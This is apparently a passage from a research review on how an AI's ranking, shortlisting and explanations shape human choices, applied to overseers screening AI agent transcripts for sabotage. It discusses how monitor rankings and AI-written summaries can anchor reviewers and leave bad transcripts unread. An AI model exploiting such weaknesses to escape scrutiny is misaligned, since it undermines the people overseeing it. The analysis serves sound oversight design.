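Chen and colleagues give two causes of position bias. People may trust whoever ordered the list, or they may see the top items first. Reading further down the list weakens the second cause but may not weaken the first. Even in Thumbtack searches where the visitor had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contacts fell faster with rank than the company's estimate of professionals' quality did, so appearing on the screen did not give lower-ranked professionals an equal chance of being contacted.

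The effect of position also depends on what people are looking for. Gollapudi and Panigrahy contrast someone who searches for "cnn", and probably wants one particular website, with someone who searches for "voice recognition" and may want several sources. The first person expects the answer near the top and has little reason to go further. Clicks fall more steeply down the list for searches of that kind, though this could be partly because the lower results are less relevant. An overseer following up a colleague's tip resembles the first searcher, and one checking the week's transcripts for sabotage resembles the second. The same ranked list could therefore produce a strong position bias in one task and a weak one in another.

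Page breaks interrupt the smooth decline that both models describe. On Thumbtack, position 10 at the bottom of the first page received slightly more contacts than position 9, and far more than position 11 at the top of the next page. Within the second page, the swaps showed only a small drop between positions 11 and 19. If software shows an overseer 200 transcripts in pages of 20, it may create nine sharp drops in attention, one at each page break, and the worst positions would be just after a break. One long list avoids the breaks, but people can also stop scrolling.

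The effort of examining items affects how far down a list people look. *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search* distinguishes between information that is available, accessible and attended to. A low rank makes a transcript less accessible. Collins and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of people clicked the first search result that seemed relevant without assessing the rest. This is reasonable when a wrong click wastes only a few seconds, but when opening an item commits an overseer to 12 minutes of reading, it makes more sense to compare several summaries first. Doing so could reduce position bias in what the overseer opens, but would also make them rely more on the summaries, which an AI may have written.

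### How far this applies to paid reviewers

The people in these experiments were choosing a link, a hotel or a plumber, or passing the time on social media. Most had no duty to read the whole list and could stop once they found something good enough, but an overseer screening for sabotage has no such stopping point. None of the experiments studied professionals working through a ranked queue, so their click rates are poor estimates of how likely an overseer is to examine an item at a given rank.

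Some evidence suggests that instructions can reduce position bias. Draws and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the government wanted their informed opinion, and required them to spend at least two minutes on the results. About 55% clicked the first result, and about 15% clicked each result from the sixth place down. In earlier studies of ordinary searching, a similar share clicked the first result, but only about 3% clicked the tenth. Teppan and Zanker, as described by Collins and colleagues, found that position mattered less than an item's appeal when people were encouraged to examine a list closely. The warnings in the British election experiment also led people further down the list. Paid reviewers with clear instructions should therefore show less position bias than web searchers, but even Draws and colleagues' participants clicked the first result more than three times as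 often as the tenth.

Requiring reviewers to read every item can guarantee only that they open each one. Overloaded code reviewers in a study by He and colleagues increasingly approved changes without comment. Similarly, reviewers who must reach rank 200 by Friday may open the last 50 transcripts but only skim them. The company's records would then show a 100% chance of examination at every rank, even though reviewers became less likely to recognise a bad transcript towards the end of the list. Unlike a count of opened transcripts, records of reading time by rank would help to reveal this.

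Unlike experimental participants, reviewers also use the same ranking for months. Demsyn-Jones suggests that people read a list differently depending on how good they expect its order to be, and worried that visitors who noticed a random order would stop trusting the site. By the same reasoning, if an AI usually puts real misbehaviour near the top, overseers would learn to put little effort into the lower ranks. This would usually be reasonable, but it would make them less likely to catch the AI's occasional serious mistake. Repeated exposure may also strengthen effects on opinion. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* reports that when people saw similarly biased content several times on one platform, the shifts in their voting preferences added up. Those experiments involved undecided voters, and an investigator's view of an AI agent may not build up in the same way.

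Position bias can help an overseer when the AI's order is informative. Suppose an overseer has 200 summaries and time to open 150 of the transcripts. As before, 11 of the first 100 transcripts are bad and 4 of the second 100. An overseer who favours the top, opening 90% of the first 100 and 60% of the second, will open 12.3 bad transcripts on average, compared with 11.25 for one who opens 75% of each. If the order were no better than chance, with 7.5 bad transcripts expected in each half, both ways of reading would give 11.25.

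Position bias does harm when the overseer knows something the AI does not. For example, someone who has investigated a particular tool might be able to tell from a transcript's summary that an agent used the tool strangely. They would have opened the transcript if it were at rank 10, but at rank 150 they are less likely to read the summary, or to trust their suspicion over the AI's low ranking. The oversight team then loses the independent knowledge it wanted from a human reviewer.

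A team could measure the effect of position with Thumbtack's method, randomly swapping neighbouring transcripts and comparing how often reviewers open or flag similar transcripts in the higher and lower positions. Thumbtack had a large marketplace's traffic, but one overseer reading 200 transcripts a week would need a long time to get a clear answer. Shuffling the whole shortlist in some weeks would be quicker, but if reviewers tire as they go, they would read some of the most suspicious transcripts when they are least alert.

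## How displayed order influences judgment, and when a shortlist helps

Even when an overseer reads every item on a list, the AI's order may influence what they think of each one. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models this in a choice task. An AI passes k of n items to a person, who picks one, and both make random errors when they rank the items. If their errors are independent, the two can do better together than either would alone, but if the AI's order anchors the person, they can do worse together than the AI would alone.

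### A worked example with three drafts

Donahue and colleagues assume that the items have one true order, from best to worst. Most of their results use the Mallows model, a standard formula for rankings that contain errors, in which the probability of a ranking is

P = (1/Z) × e^(−φ × d)

Here d is the number of inversions, or pairs of items ranked in the wrong order, and φ measures accuracy, so a higher φ makes rankings close to the truth more likely. Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

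Suppose there are three draft answers, with draft 1 the best and draft 3 the worst, and e^(−φ) is 0.5. Each inversion then halves a ranking's weight. The weights of the six possible rankings add up to 2.625, and a ranking's probability is its weight divided by this total.

| Ranking | Inversions | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
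| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

Draft 1 comes first in the top two rows, so a person or an AI working alone picks it 57.1% of the time. Suppose instead that the AI shows the person its top two drafts without revealing their order, and the person picks the one they rank higher.

- The AI shows drafts 1 and 2 in 57.1% of cases. The person ranks draft 1 above draft 2 with a probability of 66.7%.
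- It shows drafts 1 and 3 in 28.6% of cases. The person ranks draft 1 above draft 3 with a probability of 76.2%.
- It shows drafts 2 and 3 in the other 14.3%, and the person cannot pick draft 1.

The success rate is 0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.762, or 59.9%.

In 10.9% of cases, the AI removes a worse draft that the person would have picked, and the person picks draft 1 instead. In another 8.2%, the AI removes draft 1 when the person would have picked it without the AI. This second figure is the counterfactual harm, and subtracting it from the first gives the net gain of 2.7 percentage points.

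### Why two imperfect rankings can beat one

Donahue and colleagues explain the gain by comparing the pair with the AI alone. They call it a "good event" when the pair picks the best item but the AI alone would not have, and a "bad event" when the reverse happens.

Suppose draft 1 is the best of three drafts. The AI ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the person ranks them 2, 1, 3, so each would pick the wrong draft alone. But if the AI shows the person only its top two, it removes draft 2, which the person wrongly preferred, and the person then correctly picks draft 1 over draft 3.

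Swapping drafts 1 and 3 in both rankings turns this good event into a bad one. The AI's ranking becomes 1, 3, 2 and the person's becomes 2, 3, 1, so the person sees the best draft but picks draft 3. Every good event has exactly one bad counterpart of this kind, so the person and the AI can gain only if good events are more likely than their bad counterparts.

With a shortlist of two, the swap removes one inversion from the AI's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. If the AI and the person are equally accurate, the bad event is never more probable than the good event it is paired with, and is sometimes much less probable. For example, if the AI's ranking is 3, 1, 2 and the person's is 1, 2, 3, the good event is four times as probable as the paired bad event. In the worked example, good events happen 20.0% of the time and bad events 17.2%. Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist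 of two beats either the AI or the person alone, however many items the AI starts with, if the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

When one party is more accurate, the pair's success depends on which one it is. Suppose one finds the best of the three drafts 64.1% of the time alone and the other 57.1%. The pair succeeds 64.4% of the time if the person is the better judge, but only 62.3% if the AI is, which is worse than the AI alone. A more accurate AI includes the best draft more often, but the person still has to recognise it. If a team wants a person to make the final choice anyway, the relevant comparison is with the person alone, and the better AI's shortlist raises that person's success rate from 57.1% to 62.3%.

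### What anchoring does to the gain

To model anchoring, Donahue and colleagues change the distance that determines how probable each of the person's rankings is:

d = (1 − w) × d(true order, person's ranking) + w × d(AI's order, person's ranking)

Each distance on the right counts the pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The anchoring weight, w, runs from 0, where the person's errors are independent of the AI's, to 1, where the person treats the AI's order as the truth and adds their own errors to it.

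The table applies this formula to the three drafts. The AI alone still succeeds 57.1% of the time.

| Anchoring weight | Success with the AI's top two, in order | Success with all three drafts, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| 0.25 | 57.0% | 53.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The shortlist's advantage over the AI alone disappears at a weight of just under a quarter. The full ranking gives the person access to every draft, but it does worse than the shortlist at every weight. So the best option in this choice task is a shortlist with its order hidden.

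Donahue and colleagues prove that at an anchoring weight of 1, the pair does worse than the AI alone, regardless of the shortlist's length or either party's accuracy. In their simulations with five items and weaker anchoring, the pair gained only if the weight was small, the shortlist was short, or both. They note that under anchoring, showing the person a single item may be the most accurate choice. But the person would then have nothing to decide, which defeats the purpose of human oversight.

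The formula probably overstates the damage because it leaves out any benefit of anchoring. In the formula, an anchored person is no more likely than an independent one to pick draft 1 from the top two, even when the AI ranks all three drafts correctly. Real people may well do better when they see correct advice. A fully anchored person might also just take the AI's first item, in which case the person and AI together would do as well as the AI alone, rather than worse.

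But showing the order wouldn't help even an ideal reader in this example. Someone who saw the AI's whole ranking and combined it perfectly with their own would find the best draft 59.9% of the time, exactly as often as someone who picks their favourite from the unordered pair. Knowing the order helps when the AI is clearly a better judge than the person.

Even without anchoring, a person and an AI might make the same mistakes because, as Donahue and colleagues point out, they may rely on related sources of information. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports a similar finding from MIT researchers, that decisions can get worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. If an overseer and a monitor both rely on an agent's misleading account of its own work, hiding the monitor's ranking will not make their errors independent.

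### Where the model applies

The model assumes that the person never sees the full list, because either the filter is strict or there are too many items to read. With a lenient filter, the person could sometimes recover the best draft in the 14.3% of cases where the AI removes it. Donahue and colleagues mention people who read down the AI's ranking until they find something good enough, but leave this for future work. They also count only the best item as a success, so picking the second-best draft is as bad as picking the worst. The results depend less on the Mallows formula, since simulations gave similar results when each party instead saw every item's true value plus random noise.

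A screening task has no single best item, so the 59.9% figure has no equivalent there, but anchoring could still reduce recall. Suppose low ranks made the overseer with 10,000 transcripts less suspicious, so that they recognised 60% rather than 80% of the four bad ones between ranks 101 and 200. Recall would fall from 60% to 56% even though they read the same transcripts.

### When the AI's preferences differ from the person's

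A single true order makes sense for a medical diagnosis, but less so for a choice between routes or drafts, where people want different things. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to cases where the AI and the person value the items differently.

In their example, a driver called Alice likes route 1 best, then route 2, then route 3. Because her information is imperfect, she mistakes route 2 for the best one 10% of the time, but she never confuses route 1 with route 3. An AI that shared her preferences would show routes 1 and 2, and she would pick route 1 in 90% of cases, as often as without help. An AI with different preferences might show routes 1 and 3, and she would then always pick route 1. The second AI helps her more, even though it is a worse judge of what she likes, because it removes route 2, the only route she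 confuses with the best.

The difference hurts when the AI removes the item the person likes best. Suppose the AI sometimes leaves out route 1 and shows Alice only routes 2 and 3. On her own, Alice picks route 1 90% of the time, so the AI improves her chances only if its shortlist includes route 1 more than 90% of the time. Otherwise, how much she loses depends on how much worse the remaining routes are. Song and colleagues argue more generally that an AI should make different mistakes from the person, as long as those mistakes are not too serious. An AI that reliably includes the best option but ranks the runners-up differently from the person can help more than one that ranks every option the same way.

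One AI often serves many people, who may disagree. Song and colleagues show that the AI with the greatest total benefit always ranks the same items in the same way. In some cases, however, only an AI that ranks with some randomness can make every type of person better off than they would be alone. If two groups have different favourites and a fixed shortlist leaves out one of those favourites, the group that prefers it can never choose it. Varying the shortlist gives both groups a chance to choose their favourite.

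### How AI verdicts changed screeners' decisions

The strength of anchoring is an assumption in these models. To measure how much an AI's opinion influences real reviewers, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners decided whether each entry they read should advance to the next round.

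An entry had to meet five criteria. Screeners regarded three as objective, such as whether a prototype existed, and two as subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, recommended a pass or a fail on each criterion. The study had three conditions: no AI advice, "black-box" advice, which gave only the verdicts, and "narrative" advice, which added written reasons. Each screener worked under two of them, in random order. All screeners could read the full entry, and a timer showed the suggested two and a half minutes for each.

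| AI advice | Entries passed | Agreement with the AI | Passed when the AI failed the entry on objective criteria | Passed when the AI failed it on subjective criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% | 40.7% | 76.3% |
| Verdicts only | 62% | 73% | 17.8% | 56.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 57% | 75% | 21.1% | 44.5% |

The AI passed only 42% of the entries, and its advice made people stricter. The written reasons made no significant difference when the AI failed an entry on objective criteria, which people could check against the text. On subjective criteria, where people working alone usually disagreed with the AI, the reasons lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 percentage points. Overall, the advice influenced experts about as much as everyone else.

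Among screeners who had the AI's reasons, those who clicked around more in an entry were likelier to overrule the AI's objective failures. Closer reading may have led them to notice the AI's mistakes, but those who already disagreed may also have looked harder for evidence.

People who follow the AI more often may still decide well, because the AI may be right. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings from external judges, and found that people who saw only verdicts selected better entries than people in the other conditions. Their results for narrative advice compared with no advice differ between versions of the paper. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both kinds of advice beat human screening alone, but that adding reasons brought no extra improvement. *AI explanations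 may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version, in which bare verdicts improved decisions and narrative advice did not. The reasons led people to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and to overrule the AI less often when it was wrong. In every version, adding reasons made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions.

### Deference to AI, and resistance to it

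In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this, and chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the agent's preference was random, the excess agreement could not have come from the specialists and the agent noticing the same facts. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A team therefore cannot measure anchoring just by asking its reviewers whether the AI influenced them.

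AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions. The researchers arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but with AI available they almost never did, whether they had asked for the advice or the screen displayed it automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. A reviewer who sees a high-confidence score may likewise stop marking unclear transcripts for a second opinion.

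But people sometimes give an AI too little weight. Researchers interviewed by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, described fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. Some overruled it even when its estimate was 95%. So a team should find out whether its own reviewers follow the AI too much or too little before choosing a remedy.

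### Hiding the order, the scores or the reasons

Shuffling a shortlist hides the AI's order but keeps its selection. In the example with three drafts and an anchoring weight of 0.5, success would rise from 53.8% to 59.9% if shuffling removed the anchoring completely. The evidence for shuffling comes from the model, since Donahue and colleagues did not test it on people. Reviewers also need to know that the order is random, or they may assume the AI ranked the first item highest and anchor on it.

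Hiding the scores is equally important, because a reviewer can reconstruct the order from them. Even without scores, a reviewer of a filtered shortlist knows that the AI considered every item on it suspicious. Mixing in some randomly chosen transcripts, without marking them, would weaken that signal but give the reviewer more to read.

A team can also show the AI's verdict but hide its reasons. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends this for screening new ideas, based on Lane and colleagues' results. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) also supports hiding the reasons. In an experiment with 752 people who played hiring managers, seeing the AI's reasoning made them trust the AI more but use less of the knowledge that only they had. That knowledge is often why a team wants a human reviewer. Reasons can still help if they direct the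 reader to something checkable, such as the line of a transcript where an agent deleted a file.

### Broad tiers in place of exact scores

Software can show only which broad tier a score falls into, instead of hiding the score entirely. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) explain in *Calibrated Coarsening* how giving people less information can improve their decisions. Suppose an AI estimates a 58% chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and approving the loan is the right decision whenever that chance is above 50%. A loan officer who gives the AI's estimate too little weight might refuse. If the software shows only that the score is above 50%, it groups this applicant with others at 80% or 90%, and the officer is more likely to approve.

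The cutoff has to be in the right place, and Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, under conditions they expect to hold in many settings, the best cutoff is close to the score at which someone who knew only the score would change their decision. They tested this on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each made ten practice decisions and then 50 more on real loan applications, ten under each of five experimental conditions, and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. The AI was trained on the records of 300,000 applicants.

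| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The cut at 50% beat every other condition, and with it specialists decided about three seconds faster per application than with the exact probability. The badly placed cuts did no better than the exact probability. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, so most conditions improved little on that rule.

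The specialists would have been right 82% of the time if they had followed the AI on every application. They had no useful information that the AI lacked, but they gave their own impressions too much weight. The two-tier display helped by making them follow the AI more closely, not by protecting them from anchoring. If an overseer knows things that a monitor does not, the same display could lead the overseer to disregard that knowledge.

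Grouping transcripts into tiers helps by hiding small differences in rank. An overseer who receives 200 transcripts in one "high suspicion" tier has no reason to judge the 150th more leniently than the tenth. But the cutoff between tiers then matters more, and it would usually belong far below a 50% probability of sabotage, because missing sabotage is much worse than reading a harmless transcript.

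### Asking for the person's judgment first

In Donahue and colleagues' model, the person's errors are independent of the AI's if the person settles on a ranking before seeing the AI's ranking. This suggests asking reviewers to record their own judgment first, which several of Lane and colleagues' screeners requested in follow-up interviews. Recording it first would take extra time and effort on every entry.

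The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have people form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, measures of this kind slightly reduced over-reliance but did not clearly improve performance. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's signal first, and whether they gave an estimate before seeing both. Neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions. These specialists already trusted their own impressions too much, so there may have been little anchoring on the AI's signal to prevent.

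Recording a judgment of each transcript before seeing its score also cannot make a reviewer independent of the AI's selection, because the AI still determines which transcripts the reviewer can judge.

### Showing evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes that an AI should give people evidence for and against each option and leave the conclusion to them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations led them to give a positive answer on less evidence than people without recommendations required. In screening, this shift changes the balance between false alarms and missed cases, even if a reviewer is no better at telling good transcripts from bad ones.

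*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests having the AI write the strongest case for an idea before people score it, because evaluators tend to notice risks more readily than promise. Herdagdelen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their agent made the best honest case for an option picked by coin flip, and that was usually enough to get the option chosen. Presenting both sides should reduce this danger, but the AI still selects the evidence for each side, so reviewers need the original transcript to find anything it left out.

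## Experiments in which people could choose only from the AI's options

In most of the experiments described so far, people could ignore the AI's advice. A research group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany has tested a stricter design, in which an AI narrows the options and the person must choose from those that remain. In two large experiments, people did better this way than when they chose on their own from all the options. These results are the strongest experimental evidence for filtering, and both come from choice tasks.

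### How to build a shortlist with a known error rate

The first experiment used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns an AI's scores into a set of possible answers. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the correct answer, and the method uses past cases to calculate the score cutoff that achieves this.

Suppose a classifier, an AI that sorts photographs into categories, gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1. The designer first runs it on a calibration set, a collection of photographs whose true labels the designer already knows. For each photograph, the designer records

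s = 1 − (the classifier's score for the true label)

so a high value of s means that the classifier did badly. If there are m photographs and the designer accepts an error rate of α, the cutoff q is the k-th smallest of these values, where k is (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The set for a new photograph contains every label with a score of at least 1 − q.

With 120 calibration photographs and an error rate of 10%, k is 121 × 0.9, which rounds up to 109. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its value of s is equally likely to fall in any of the 121 positions among theirs, so the probability that it falls at or below the 109th smallest is 109/121, or about 90%. This is true even if the classifier is poor, but the sets must then be larger.

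Suppose q is 0.85, so a label needs a score of at least 0.15 to enter the set. If the classifier gives a blurry photograph 0.55 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for bear, the set contains cat and dog. A clear photograph of a car may get a set with one label, and the set is empty if no label reaches 0.15.

When people must choose from the set, their accuracy is the chance that the set contains the true label, multiplied by the chance that they pick it when it does. A larger set is more likely to contain the true label but is harder to choose from. In the table, the 76% comes from the experiment described below, and the other figures are illustrative.

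| Sets that contain the true label | Person picks it when it is there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing removed) | 76% | 76% |
| 98% | 87% | 85% |
| 95% | 93% | 88% |
| 85% | 96% | 82% |

### Why people did worse with an "Other" button

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested the method on 1,200 distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, each with one of 16 labels. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. The 2,751 online participants made 194,407 choices. In the strict version, they had to pick a label from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and pick a label from outside the set. In both versions, they could pick any label if the set was empty.

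The researchers tested every cutoff that their 120 calibration photographs allowed. People were more accurate with the strict version at every cutoff that gave competitive results. The paper plots these accuracies as curves without stating the best values. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) reports 91.9% accuracy with strict sets on photographs with the same level of distortion, compared with 77.1% without help. But the 91.9% is for simulated people, whose choices follow a statistical model based on the mistakes that real people made alone.

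An "Other" button can help people answer correctly only when the set lacks the true label. Since people were less accurate overall when they had the button, it must have caused more errors on photographs whose set contained the true label than it prevented on the others. Within the lenient version, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also counted fewer correct answers when the set lacked the true label than wrong answers when the set contained it. That count is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy, because some of the wrong answers were labels from the set, a mistake people can also make in the strict version.

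A rough calculation shows why overriding the set was likely to lower accuracy. Take 1,000 photographs, sets that contain the true label 95% of the time, and people whose errors are independent of the classifier's. Working alone, people would label 760 photographs correctly, including 38 for which the set lacks the true label. They would get those 38 right only by overriding the set. They would mislabel another 228 photographs for which the set contains the true label. If half of those wrong answers lie outside the set, people could use the set to detect 114 mistakes. People who always override the set leave those mistakes uncorrected, so they lose accuracy overall if they could have used the set to find the true label in more than a third of the 114 cases.

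By contrast, a better judge, who is right 98% of the time alone, would save 49 answers by overriding the same sets and waste at most 10 warnings. The case for a strict filter is therefore strongest when the AI is more reliable than the reviewer and the reviewer cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

People also picked the true label more often from smaller sets, provided that the set contained it and the photograph was not too easy. When a set contains only one label, however, the person has no choice to make, and whether the answer is correct depends entirely on the classifier. A strict filter can therefore raise accuracy partly by taking decisions away from people.

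### A firefighting game with a narrower choice of moves

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the photograph experiment as one in which people and AI together did better than either alone, and examines whether narrowing the options also helps with a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 rounds of a game about a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, while the fire could spread from other burning tiles to their neighbours. The score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ended.

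An AI agent trained on the game gave each burning tile a value, and the software rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1. The player could then choose any tile whose value was within a margin, ε, of the best one, with a little randomness added. At ε = 0, the player could choose little besides the AI's top-rated tile, and at ε = 1, they could choose any burning tile. Players did best when ε was about 0.1, earning an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the AI agent.

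The reward falls by one for each tile that catches fire, so these percentages seem to measure forest lost rather than forest saved. On that reading, if people alone lost 40 tiles, people choosing from the AI's options would lose about 28 and the AI agent about 29. Most of the gain therefore came from bringing players close to the AI's performance, and the players' own judgment added a little more. The small margin over the AI may be overstated, since it comes from the best of several dozen values of ε.

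The software faded the barred tiles but left them on the screen, so players could see the whole fire and which moves the AI had ruled out. A player who thought the AI had barred the best move could see that move, unlike an overseer whose filter hides transcripts. The experiment did not test whether seeing the barred tiles helped. It also had no group that saw the AI's values for all the tiles and could choose any of them, and such a group might have done just as well.

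### How much harm a strict set can do

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) also studied the harm their own design can cause, in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Counterfactual harm occurs here when a person who answers correctly alone would have answered incorrectly with the set. Measuring it requires an assumption, because a person who has answered once cannot answer again under identical conditions.

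Their main assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that anyone who picks the true label from a larger set would also pick it from a smaller set that still contains it. Working alone amounts to choosing from the largest set, the full list. If a person is right alone and the true label stays in the set, the assumption implies that they will still be right, so there is no harm. If the true label is missing, a strict set forces them to be wrong. It follows that

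counterfactual harm = share of cases in which the person is right alone and the set lacks the true label

A team can estimate this before anyone uses the system, from people's unaided answers and the sets the AI would have shown them. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues starts from the answers people give with the system, so a team could apply it only after exposing people to the harm.

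The assumption could fail because removing some options may change how the rest look, and a person may start to doubt a correct answer after seeing what the AI left beside it. Straitouri and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version that experiments can test, which is that people are, on average, at least as accurate with a smaller set that contains the true label. Under this version, the formula above gives only the lowest possible harm. The highest possible figure adds every case in which the person is wrong on their own and the set contains the true label. In the example of 1,000 photographs, harm could lie between 3.8% and 26.6%. The researchers acknowledge that this range is often wide.

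Under the main assumption, a designer can choose a limit on harm and use only cutoffs that meet it. With n recorded cases, the rule is

(number of harmed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 120 recorded cases, a 5% limit allows five harmed cases, but a 1% limit allows none. A strict limit therefore needs many more cases to avoid rejecting acceptable cutoffs.

When the researchers applied this to the distorted photographs, every cutoff that removed labels did some harm, and harm traded off against accuracy. A 1% limit on harm ruled out the most accurate cutoffs, although their harm was close to 1%. On less distorted photographs, the trade-off almost disappeared. If the main assumption holds, the harm in this task was small compared with the gain in accuracy.

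An example from De Toni and colleagues shows that the harm can be much larger. The true label is A in 40% of cases, B in 35% and C in 25%. When the true label is A, the person guesses at random among all three. When it is B or C, the person picks correctly 60% of the time and otherwise picks A. Alone, the person is right 49% of the time. Offering only B and C gives the highest accuracy, 60%, because it removes A, the only label that the person confuses with B or C. But it also removes the most likely answer, which the person would have picked in a third of the cases where it was true. The counterfactual harm is therefore 13%, even though average accuracy rises by 11 percentage points.

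Conformal prediction would not produce that set, because it always keeps the labels with the highest scores. This lowers accuracy in the example, but the difference was small in simulations on the distorted photographs, where De Toni and colleagues' method for finding more accurate sets reached 92.5% and conformal prediction reached 91.9%. In that setting, a designer could always keep the AI's highest-scoring answer while losing little accuracy.

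*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a scheme in which the person and the AI build a set of answers together, with a rule against counterfactual harm. As *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) explains, the person first proposes a set of answers. If the set contains the true answer, the AI must keep that answer with high probability, and if it does not, the AI should add it with high probability. This would give a reviewer some protection against losing an option they already thought plausible.

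### An "Other" button is not a ranked list

The lenient version in the photograph experiment was still a shortlist. People saw the shortlisted labels and needed an extra step to reach the others, which had no indication of how likely the AI considered them. With a full ranking, they would have seen all 16 labels in the AI's order. The experiment therefore shows that strict filtering beat one kind of lenient filtering, but not whether it would have beaten ranking.

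Searches of preprints found no trial that gave some people an AI's complete ranking and others a filtered shortlist. In the closest study, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people were each asked to label 16 photographs, using 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI help. The others saw the AI's top label, its top ten labels in order with their scores, or a conformal set, also in order but without scores. Everyone could search for and choose any label.

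On ordinary photographs, people with the sets were no more accurate than people with the top ten, and sometimes less accurate. People with the sets did better on photographs the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost, a kind of image the AI had not trained on. Differences in what the two displays contained probably explain much of this. The table covers the harder photographs, with ten in each row.

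| Photographs | Top ten contained the true label | Set contained the true label | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smaller sets | 100% | 90% | 8 |
| Ordinary, larger sets | 90% | 90% | 52 |
| Distorted, smaller sets | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Distorted, larger sets | 20% | 90% | 91 |

On ordinary photographs, the top ten contained the true label at least as often as the sets did. On distorted ones, the top ten usually missed the true label, while the sets grew long enough to include it. Zhang and colleagues were thus comparing two ways to decide where a list ends, and people could always choose a label that wasn't on it. Their results favour showing more options when the AI is unsure, which both a lenient filter and a ranking can do.

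Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that some of Zhang and colleagues' participants chose a label themselves and then checked whether the set contained it, while others used the set from the start to limit the labels they considered. The first method gives reviewers an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, but reviewers who must choose from the set can't act on that opinion when the set excludes it.

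A direct trial would use the same AI scores to give one group a strict set and another the full ranking, and show a third group every option in random order. With 16 labels, people can easily read the whole ranking, so they would not miss options for lack of time. The ranking's main disadvantages would be anchoring and the difficulty of choosing among more options. With thousands of items, people could miss options because they would not have time to read them all, so results from 16 labels would be of little use for predicting how well a ranking works at that scale.

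### From photographs to AI oversight

In both Max Planck experiments, the AI did better than the participants, who were members of the public recruited online. A filter that forces such people towards the AI's answer will usually help them. Specialists may gain less, although there is some evidence that they also benefit from sets of options. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which an AI tool that suggested a set of possible skin conditions improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

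Each photograph also had exactly one correct label, drawn from a fixed list of familiar ones. Someone investigating why an AI agent deleted a file may need an explanation that is not on any list. When someone compares two draft answers to an open question, there may be no correct choice, so a designer could not say how often a shortlist contained the correct one.

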